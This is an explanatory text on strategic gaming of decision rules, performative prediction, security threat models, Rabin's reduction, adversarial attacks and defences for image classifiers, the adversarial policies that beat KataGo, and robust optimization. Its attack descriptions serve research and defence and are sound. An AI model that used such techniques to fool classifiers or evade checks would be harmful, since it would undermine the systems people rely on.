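Suppose 100 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the 40 who score 60 or higher are qualified. The table shows what happens at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected | Total paid by unqualified | Total paid by qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
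| 75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With a threshold of 70, the school makes no mistakes. Adjusting is no longer worthwhile for the unqualified applicants, but the qualified ones with scores between 60 and 70 now have to do it to get in. Applicants spend the same total as before, but now all of it is spent by people who deserved a place anyway. The applicant who starts at 60 spends 1 to get a place worth 1, so she gains nothing from being qualified.

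Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. They define the *social burden* as the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted. In the example it is zero at a threshold of 60 and 0.125 at 70. Once people adapt, an institution can improve on the accuracy of the threshold that was best beforehand only by raising the social burden. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions will often do better with a threshold between the two extremes. After a disaster, for example, an aid organization doesn't want to waste supplies on people who exaggerate, but it can't require very costly proof from people who have lost their homes.

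The burden also falls unevenly. If gaining a point takes some applicants 0.2 units of effort instead of 0.1, they can raise their scores by only 5 points. At a threshold of 70, the school rejects the qualified ones who start between 60 and 65. A threshold of 65 would be right for them, but it would let in unqualified applicants who need less effort to gain a point, so no single threshold is right for everybody.

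Even when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, a higher threshold hurts a group more if its qualified members tend to score lower. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold widened the gap between the groups in how much effort qualified borrowers needed to reach it. The researchers used real scores but assumed how hard they were to raise.

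### What faking costs

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how hard different behaviours are to change in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders set credit limits by how people use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use and paid people to change it. In some weeks it paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. An extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25, whereas an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. The researchers had also held focus groups to find the easiest tricks and discussed ways of changing each behaviour with every participant, much as a company might hire hackers to look for weaknesses.

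In other weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. An ordinary rule gives the most weight to the behaviour that best predicted income before anyone had a reason to pretend. The researchers' rule uses the weights that predict best after people have responded, so it relies less on behaviour that is easy to fake. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average, and that of the new rules by about 8%. The income rules had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even when nobody was pretending.

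The experiment also shows why a school can't solve the problem just by raising its threshold. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than people at the 10th. In the admissions example, that would be like one applicant making up 25 points while another makes up 10. If everybody could make up the same number of points, the school could add that number to its threshold and decide every case correctly. When abilities differ, a high score may come from a good applicant or from a weaker one who is better at gaming the test.

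Governments face the same problem when they decide who is poor enough to receive help. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for a benefit programme and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also cite a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey.

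### Gaming and improvement

Björkegren and colleagues consider only behaviour that doesn't affect the outcome, such as sending extra texts, which doesn't make anyone richer. The table of thresholds likewise assumed that applicants who raise their scores don't become better applicants. Suppose instead that they gain their extra points by studying, and that anyone who reaches 60 this way is as good as someone who started there. The original threshold of 60 is then right for all 50 people it accepts. Raising it to 70 would discourage the ten who start between 50 and 60 from studying, and the school would lose ten good students. The scores before and after a school announces a rule can be identical in both cases, so the school can't tell from them alone whether to raise its threshold.

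*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes *gaming* from *improvement* by cause and effect. Gaming changes the prediction but not the quality it is meant to predict, while improvement changes both. The paper's example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If better engineers merely tend to contribute more, the rule only encourages contributions. The company's records would show the same correlation in either case.

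They also proved that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose a method could take any dataset, along with how hard each variable is to change, and either produce a rule that leads people to improve or report that none exists. One could give it the data on engineers and specify that everything except open-source contributions is extremely hard to change. If the method found a rule, contributions must improve skill, and if it reported that none exists, they must not. Repeating this for each pair of directly linked variables would reveal which one affects the other. Observational data alone generally can't establish that, so the method must also have used causal knowledge. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way can always improve its effect.

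Miller and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the task impossible, since a company can run experiments. It can even encourage improvement with a measure that has no effect on the quality it wants. An exam mark doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark, students will study. The outcome therefore depends on how hard each way of raising the measure is, as well as on what causes the quality, and intuition can be wrong about either. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't make employees more productive, though it sounds plausible that it would.

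They also point out that people usually judge a response from the operator's point of view. But someone who games an unfair rule may have a legitimate reason.

### Predictions that change their own data

In practice, many institutions wait for the data to change and then retrain, without modeling costs or studying causes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when repeated retraining stabilizes. The paper defines a prediction as *performative* if using it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, but a prediction can be performative without anyone gaming it. Researchers in robust optimization call the general situation decision-dependent uncertainty.

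Suppose a navigation service forecasts the number of cars on a road, and drivers stay away if the forecast is high. The actual number is 1,000 minus half the forecast. Each day the service uses the previous day's count as its new forecast. Starting from a forecast of zero, the counts are 1,000, then 500, 750 and 625, and they approach 667. A forecast of 667 produces about 667 cars, so the service keeps that forecast.

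Perdomo and colleagues call a model's settings, θ, a *stable point* if no other settings would do better on D(θ), the data that arise when people use that model. Retraining a model at a stable point on D(θ) therefore leaves it unchanged.

If drivers react more strongly, so that the number of cars is 1,000 minus 1.5 times the forecast, there is still a stable point, at 400. But a forecast of 500 produces 250 cars, and if each count becomes the next forecast, the following counts are 625, about 63 and about 906. Soon the road alternates between empty and full. Retraining moves the forecast away from the stable point because each error produces a larger one in the opposite direction.

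The general condition for convergence is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, or how much the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss is the penalty for prediction errors. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if εβ/γ is below 1. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes this condition as the data's sensitivity to the model being small relative to the curvature of the loss. In the traffic example with squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1. It was 0.5 for the first group of drivers and 1.5 for the second.

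Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these requirements is not met. Yes-or-no decisions are a particular problem. If an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, no forecast is stable, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100% forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) warns that the same can happen whenever institutions act on whether a prediction passes a threshold, as schools and lenders often do.

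Smooth responses guarantee that a stable point exists even when people react strongly, but that point may be very hard to find. The same paper reports a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, outside the convergence condition, the search is PPAD-hard. As with finding equilibria in games, nobody knows a fast general method for it. Finding the best rule can be hard too. Hardt and colleagues found fast methods for some simple kinds of cost, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general problem in strategic classification as computationally intractable.

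Retraining can also settle on a poor rule. Suppose the school with the 100 applicants starts with a threshold of 60 and learns each year which applicants were qualified. Most of those bunched at 60 weren't, so next year it requires 61. The threshold keeps rising until about 65, where half of the bunched applicants are qualified and rejecting them all would be no more accurate than accepting them. The school stops there and keeps admitting five unqualified applicants. It could have avoided every mistake by anticipating the response and choosing 70, but qualified applicants spend only a quarter as much raising their scores at 65 as they would at 70.

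A designer who does anticipate the response may be tempted to exploit it. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers chosen for illustration, an event has a 70% chance of happening, plus a fifth of the amount by which its forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. But a forecaster who wants the lowest average squared error should announce 83%. The event then happens only 77% of the time, but the exaggerated forecast has made it more predictable and reduced the average error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The people in this example aren't gaming anything, but the forecaster improves the accuracy score by making the event more likely, which may not be what anybody wanted from a forecast.

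### Several optimizers at once

Firms often adapt to each other as well as to a rule. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five ways this can go wrong. Three involve an opponent who exploits gaps in another system's model, feeds it false or selected evidence, or takes control of the computers that system runs on. The other two, *accidental steering* and *coordination failure*, can happen even if everyone wants the same thing.

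In accidental steering, several parties push a system past a limit that none would have reached alone. Suppose ten fishing fleets work in separate regions, and the fish population will collapse if their total catch exceeds 100 tonnes. Each fleet sees only its own waters and raises its catch from 9 tonnes to 11, so the total rises from 90 to 110 and the population collapses. An inspector who examined each fleet separately would find nothing alarming, and looking for a motive would not help, because the collapse hurts every fleet.

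Coordination failure can waste resources without any such limit. In one of Manheim's models, several parties bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Suppose two laboratories have identical aims and budgets of 10 each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Manheim compares this to scientists spending so much effort on grant applications that research as a whole may suffer.

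These are toy models, which show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Manheim wrote in 2018 that the failures seen so far had caused little disruption, though he expected them to get worse as automated systems became more complex. In one real case, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 30% more. Each time both update, prices rise by about 29%, so a $100 book costs more than $20 million after 49 rounds. As with the second group of drivers, each change is larger than the last, so the process never settles.

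Neither program was designed to harm the other or the customers. But readers of a blog post about the book pointed out that someone could probably abuse such programs to get discounts by quoting prices for them to follow.

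## How security research defends against a deliberate opponent

A pricing program that follows its rivals' prices needs different defences against customers who quote false prices and an employee who can edit its code. Security researchers therefore start with a threat model, which describes the opponent's aim, knowledge, access and budget.

### The parts of a threat model

A company that scans files for malicious software faces an adversary who wants to get a malicious program past the scanner. The company may not care whether he can also make a harmless program look malicious. His knowledge could range from a full copy of the scanner to only its verdicts. His access might let him submit files but not tamper with the examples the scanner was trained on. His budget might be 1,000 submissions before the company blocks his account.

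A scanner can be safe under one threat model and useless under another. If one disguise in 5,000 works and the adversary tries disguises at random, he has an 18% chance of success with 1,000 submissions and a 98% chance with 20,000. If he had his own copy of the scanner, he could test as many disguises as he liked at home and submit only one that works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that an attack's success rate is meaningless without a threat model, and that rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable.

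*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats a threat model, which states the limits on an attacker, as necessary for testing a defence scientifically. Without these limits, either no experiment could refute the defence or a trivial one would, since an attacker with unlimited powers could overwrite the network. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the defence's claim.

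### Kerckhoffs's principle

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, the designer must assume that the opponent knows everything about the system except a small secret, such as an encryption key. This rules out relying on the opponent's ignorance of how the defence works, which designers are tempted to do.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives two conditions for a good secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an opponent who uses the system must not be able to extract it. A key can meet both conditions, but an algorithm installed on a million machines fails the first. A fixed, secret set of random numbers added to a network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the numbers by subtracting the output he expected from the output he sees.

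Publishing the algorithm also lets other people look for its flaws. Arbital quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on a cipher he invented as a student. He thought no government could break it, but years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in code-breaking.

A complex design still needs scrutiny, because added parts can introduce weaknesses. In 1926, the designers of the German Enigma machine added a part that sent every letter back through the wheels a second time. As a side effect, no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the encrypted text and reject every position where a letter matched. This ruled out more than half of the wrong positions on average.

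Arbital describes the difficulty in terms of logic. While a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every possible attack, and a thousand failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail.

### How one proof can cover every attack

Cryptographers get around this with a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some famous hard problem. One of the simplest reductions is for an encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979. The receiver multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender turns a message into a number x, squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Someone who knows the primes can work out the four numbers that x might be and pick the one that makes sense.

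Suppose an attacker has a method for finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by N, without knowing N's prime factors. Anybody could then use this method to factor N. With N = 77, for example, they might pick 9, whose square is 81 and leaves a remainder of 4. They give the method only the 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 4 (2, 9, 68 and 75), and the 4 doesn't show which one they picked. If the method returns 2, the difference 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 9 or 68, they learn nothing and try again with another number. Each attempt has an even chance of working, so the chance of twenty failures in a row is below one in a million.

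A method that breaks the scheme in a day would therefore factor N in about two days on average. Even a method that takes a day and works only 1% of the time would factor N in about 200 days. So if factoring N takes a thousand years of computing, no such method exists. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker's method works, so it covers every opponent within the computing budget, including those using techniques nobody has invented yet.

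The guarantee is still conditional, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Arbital notes that there are mathematical reasons to think it is hard for ordinary computers, but that quantum computers could do it much faster. A reduction replaces many doubts about a new scheme with one doubt about a problem that mathematicians have long studied.

### What the proof leaves out

A reduction also applies only to attackers with the access that its threat model describes. Rabin's proof concerns an attacker who sees N and the encrypted messages. If the receiver's device will decrypt any number that a stranger sends and return the answer, the stranger can pick 9, send 4 and use the answer to factor N, following the same steps that proved the scheme secure against the first attacker.

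The proof also omits something subtler, the time a real device takes to decrypt. It treats decryption as a mathematical function with only an input and an output. Suppose a key consists of 1,000 binary digits and the device does a little extra work for each digit that is 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, far too many to try. But an attacker who can separate the effect of each digit on the reply times can recover the key one digit at a time, much as in the password example. The number of measurements he needs grows with the number of digits, not the number of possible keys. Cryptographers call such a leak a *side channel*.

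An attacker who learns a key by timing the device hasn't factored anything, and the security proof is still correct. The designers can remove this leak by making the device take the same time for every key, but they first have to realize that timing can reveal the key. They may also have to consider the device's power consumption. Arbital adds that the best way to get a password is often to phone its owner and pretend to be from the IT department.

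### Training a network against its attackers

Image classifiers have no comparable reduction, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, whereas cryptographers can choose a function with a convenient structure. Machine-learning researchers have instead borrowed the practice of stating exactly what the opponent can do. In the usual threat model, the adversary knows everything about the network and may change each colour value in a given photograph by a small amount. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

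Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defender's task in a form taken from robust optimization:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's internal settings. The adversary chooses the alteration δ from the permitted set S to maximize the loss L, the penalty for a wrong answer. The defender chooses θ to minimize E, the average of these worst losses.

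*Adversarial training* alternates between attacking a network and training it to resist the attack. For CIFAR-10, the program first altered each photograph at random. In each of seven steps, it then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moved every colour value by 2 in the direction that raised the loss, and cut back any total change larger than 8. Then it adjusted the network to classify the altered photographs correctly. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs and 45.8% of those altered by a stronger, 20-step attack. A similar network with ordinary training correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs.

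The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a one-step attack with the same limit on changes to the input, it learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to the multi-step one.

They also looked for evidence that no better attack existed. For several photographs they restarted the search from 100,000 random alterations, and the final losses were always similar. They conjectured that a network which resists this search resists any attack that relies only on gradients, and compared the restriction to gradients with the cryptographers' limit on computing time. Their result is weaker than Rabin's, because it is a conjecture about one family of methods, supported by experiments, while his proof covers any method, provided that factoring is hard.

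### A guarantee made of noise

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds however skilled the attacker is. Their classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, labels each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than

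R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ is 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary limited to an alteration of size 0.64 could change 100 colour values by about 16 out of 255 each, or 1,000 of them by about 5.

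The guarantee works because altering the photograph by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the share of copies with the winning label falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. In the example, an alteration of 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 75%. The share can fall to 50%, where another label might win, only if the alteration reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the network, and they proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

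In practice, one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that the label's probability is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.23 with the same noise. More noise allows a larger radius but obscures the photograph. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of them at a radius of 0.5, where ordinary accuracy was 67%, and for 12% at a radius of 3, where ordinary accuracy was 44%.

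Like Rabin's proof, the guarantee holds only within its threat model. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it changes so many pixel values that the shifted image usually falls far outside a radius of this size.

### What a decade of defences has achieved

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained to resist attack with ordinary ones. The networks come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust network for each image collection. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The limit on changes is 8 out of 255, or 4 out of 255 for ImageNet.

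| Collection | Best ordinary network, no attack | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017. The newest entry in the ranking is from 2024, so these figures may partly reflect researchers moving on to other problems.

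*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and estimates how much larger networks and more data could improve it. The projected accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. The threat model allowed attacks that changed the correct answer, so a perfect score was not a sensible target.

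Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that people still resist adversarial examples far better than networks do. To estimate how many images a network confidently classifies as a cat, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned that label at least 90% probability. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions. Real photographs in a category varied in about 10. The images the network classifies as cats therefore fill so much of the space that almost any picture is close to one. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions tended to resist attacks better, though this correlation doesn't prove the cause.

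### Why defences kept failing

Even these results are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them, as has happened many times. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, describes this history in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He finds it surprising that researchers got so much wrong, because testing an image classifier should be easy. Testers can use a neural network's gradients to find its errors directly, whereas in ordinary software they have to hunt for bugs one by one.

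In one demonstration, Carlini tested a defence from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate, but its accuracy on the test images rose to 100% when he ran the designers' own attack. An attack that improves accuracy must be going in the wrong direction, so Carlini changed one character in its code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes a common version of this mistake, *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the errors they would have led to. An attacker who knows about the defence can estimate the gradients in another way. The paper recommends testing every defence with *adaptive* attacks, designed for that defence by people trying as hard as they can to break it. Much like the young Zimmermann, the defence's own designers find this difficult because they have to want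 the defence to fail after spending months making it work.

Carlini says that progress on CIFAR-10 levelled off after AutoAttack appeared in 2020 and made evaluation more reliable. More than 9,000 papers had produced very limited progress on what he calls a very simple problem. He acknowledges that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker has complete knowledge and control of every pixel.

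### Whether anyone attacks this way

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized the same threat model for a different reason in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Real attackers rarely need to change a given photograph imperceptibly. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could knock over a stop sign without knowing any machine learning, though papers often imagined him altering it subtly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing case.

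They also described an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. The defence makes this attack easier. By Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, the attack takes about 200 attempts on average against the best ordinary network, but only about 16 against the most robust one.

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily and repeatedly an attacker can exploit them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attacks occur. If the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, the robust one gets more answers right overall once attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. That is a high share for most products, but one successful attack may do more damage than many ordinary mistakes.

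Researchers usually defend the study of small changes as a tractable test case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* concedes that this threat model is very limited and doesn't match real threats, but argues that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Goodfellow and others had introduced the test as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

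So far, robustness to one kind of change has mostly not carried over to others. Gilmer and colleagues tested the network that Mądry's group had trained on handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its stated limits. When they changed the background without limit but kept each digit legible, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across a digit also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. *Review and Outlook*, a researcher's blog post from 2026, still calls adversarial training the only effective defence, but says that it teaches networks almost nothing about other kinds of change. The post attributes this to Goodhart's law, because researchers turned a symptom into a score and then optimized the score.

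The reply therefore justifies using the test to reject defences, since a failure shows a real weakness, but not to approve them, since a network may have learned only how to pass the test.

### The attacks on Go programs

Gilmer's complaint does not apply to the game of Go, where the rules specify exactly which moves an opponent may make and the only aim is to win. Go programs such as KataGo also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training.

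*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how specially trained programs beat KataGo, even though amateurs could beat those programs. They won mainly through *cyclic* attacks, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. Human experts learned the same attack and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, so the flaw was not limited to one network.

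Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained the program on hand-made positions that showed the attack, trained it over many rounds against new adversaries, and changed the design of the network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood adversaries newly trained to beat them. Most of the attacks that reliably worked were new versions of the cyclic attack, so the defenders knew roughly what to expect but still could not train the program to recognize every form of it.

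## How robust optimization plans for the worst case

The formula that Mądry and colleagues used to train networks against attack came from *robust optimization*. People mostly use this branch of mathematics to plan things like bridges, production and stock levels, where usually nobody wants the plan to fail. Planners don't know some of the numbers they need, such as next year's demand or the force of the wind. They specify the values those numbers could take (the *uncertainty set*) and choose the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best.

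Suppose a firm can afford only one of two projects. It estimates that project A will earn 10, give or take 6, and that project B will earn 8, give or take 1. The ordinary choice is A, because its estimate is higher. The robust choice is B, because B will earn at least 7 while A might earn only 4. By choosing B, the firm gives up 2 in estimated earnings to gain 3 in guaranteed earnings. The robust choice depends on the ranges as well as the estimates. If A's margin were 2 instead of 6, A would earn at least 8 and would be the robust choice too.

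The firm is planning as if nature moved second, saw its choice and wished it ill. In the notation of Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, the planner solves

min over x in X of max over z in Z of ℓ(x, z).

Here x is the decision, X the set of available decisions, z the unknown numbers, Z the uncertainty set and ℓ the loss.

### Wald's game against nature

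The *maximin rule* is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. It goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about losses instead of gains. His version is therefore called minimax, and it picks the decision with the smallest maximum expected loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered this reasonable when the unknown quantities have no probabilities, or when the experimenter doesn't know those probabilities.

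Wald treated a statistical decision as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player is the statistician, and the other is "interpreted as nature", according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game*. The players choose without knowing each other's choice, which makes nature less dangerous than an opponent who sees the statistician's choice before moving. Suppose a farmer has to store his seed in one of two cellars, one of which will flood. If nature moves second, it floods the cellar he picked, and he always loses the seed. But if it chooses without knowing his choice, he can pick by tossing a coin and lose the seed only half the time, whichever cellar floods.

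A planner can use the rule without believing that nature is hostile. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax decision also has the lowest expected loss under the *least favourable* probabilities, meaning those that make even the best decision's expected loss as high as possible. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming those probabilities. For the farmer, they are fifty-fifty. If one cellar had an 80% chance of flooding, he could use the other and lose the seed only 20% of the time.

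### From Soyster to the truss

An ordinary planning problem uses inequalities to express constraints such as a limit on total weight. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the inequalities with sets of possible resource requirements, one for each activity. A plan is acceptable only if every combination of requirements from those sets stays within the available resources.

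Suppose a truck has to carry 100 crates, each listed at 10 kg, give or take 1 kg. Under Soyster's approach, the truck must be able to carry 1,100 kg, in case every crate weighs 11 kg. According to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers long neglected his idea and returned to it only in the late 1990s. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998), which was part of that return, calls Soyster's version the most conservative one.

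In the general method, the planner replaces an uncertain problem with its *robust counterpart*. This means looking for the decision with the best guaranteed result among those that satisfy every constraint for every value in the uncertainty set. The uncertainty may also come from carrying out the decision. For example, a workshop that can make parts only to within 5% of the planned size has much the same problem as one that makes exact parts from inexact data.

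Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's main example is a truss, a framework of thin bars, built as an arm that has to hold a load at its far end. Given a fixed amount of material, an optimizer designed the arm with the lowest *compliance*, a measure of how much a load deforms it. They then applied a different force, only a tenth as large, and the compliance was more than 3,000 times higher than under the main load. So they added small stray loads at all ten free joints to the uncertainty set and solved the problem again.

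| Design | Compliance under the main load | Worst compliance under small stray loads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | More than 3,360 |
| Robust | 1.0024 | 1.003 |

The protection reduced the arm's performance under the main load by 0.24%. No opponent had tampered with the ordinary design. Its score counted only the main load, just as the factory manager's counted only output, so using material to resist other forces would not have improved the score.

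Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain that practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. Ordinary optimization normally returns a solution on the boundary of that set, where a slight change in the data can ruin the result. The robust counterpart's solution tends to lie well inside the set.

A solution to a robust counterpart has to satisfy the constraints for infinitely many values at once, so whether a computer can find one depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski favoured ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres, because linear planning problems with ellipsoidal uncertainty can still be solved efficiently. An ellipsoid also leaves out the extreme cases in which every value is at its worst at once. If each crate is equally likely to be 1 kg too heavy or 1 kg too light, independently of the others, the total weight has a standard deviation of 10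 kg. An ellipsoid reaching three standard deviations requires a truck that can carry 1,030 kg, instead of the 1,100 kg needed if every crate is too heavy.

### The budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simpler way to leave out the corners in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They allow any uncertain number to reach its worst value, but limit how many can do so at once. If number i can exceed its estimate by at most dᵢ and actually exceeds it by ξᵢ, the limit is

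ξ₁/d₁ + ξ₂/d₂ + … + ξₙ/dₙ ≤ Γ.

Γ is the *budget of uncertainty*. A number that moves to its worst value uses one unit of the budget, and a number that moves halfway there uses half a unit. The truck needs to carry 1,000 kg with a budget of 0, 1,030 kg with a budget of 30, and 1,100 kg, which is Soyster's figure, with a budget of 100.

Bertsimas and Sim proved a bound on how often such a plan will fail. If every number stays within its range, and the errors are independent and symmetric around the estimates, the probability of violating a constraint with n uncertain numbers is at most

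exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

With 100 crates and a budget of 30, this bound is exp(−900/200), or about 1.1%. A budget for 30 bad crates protects against errors in all 100 because some crates will be too light and partly offset the heavy ones. The bound is cautious because it covers every symmetric distribution. If each crate is equally likely to be 1 kg over or 1 kg under, the actual chance of exceeding 1,030 kg is about 0.1%. As the number of crates grows, the budget can be a smaller share of the total. With 10,000 crates, a budget of 300 gives the same 1.1%.

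The bound fails if the errors have a common cause. A faulty scale that reads 1 kg low would make every crate 1 kg heavier than its label, for a total of 1,100 kg. A shipper who pays by declared weight might understate every crate by 1 kg on purpose, and each would still be within its stated range.

An optimizer's choices can also produce more error than the budget covers. Suppose 1,000 crates each weigh exactly 10 kg, but their labels are wrong by up to 1 kg in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A loader who wants a light load picks the 100 crates with the lowest labels, which average about 9.1 kg. With a budget of 30, the plan allows for 910 + 30 = 940 kg, but the load weighs 1,000 kg. The labels were right on average across the warehouse, and the loader wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but by choosing the lowest labels he picked crates whose labels were all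 too low. Soyster's rule would have allowed for 910 + 100 = 1,010 kg, which is enough.

### Guarding against every distribution near the data

A planner who has some data may know more than the range of possible values but less than their exact probabilities. *Stochastic programming* picks the decision with the best average outcome under one assumed probability distribution. Kuhn and colleagues note that if that distribution is wrong, the planner is exposed to the optimizer's curse. *Distributionally robust optimization* instead uses a set of distributions, called the *ambiguity set*, and picks the decision with the best average outcome under the worst distribution in the set.

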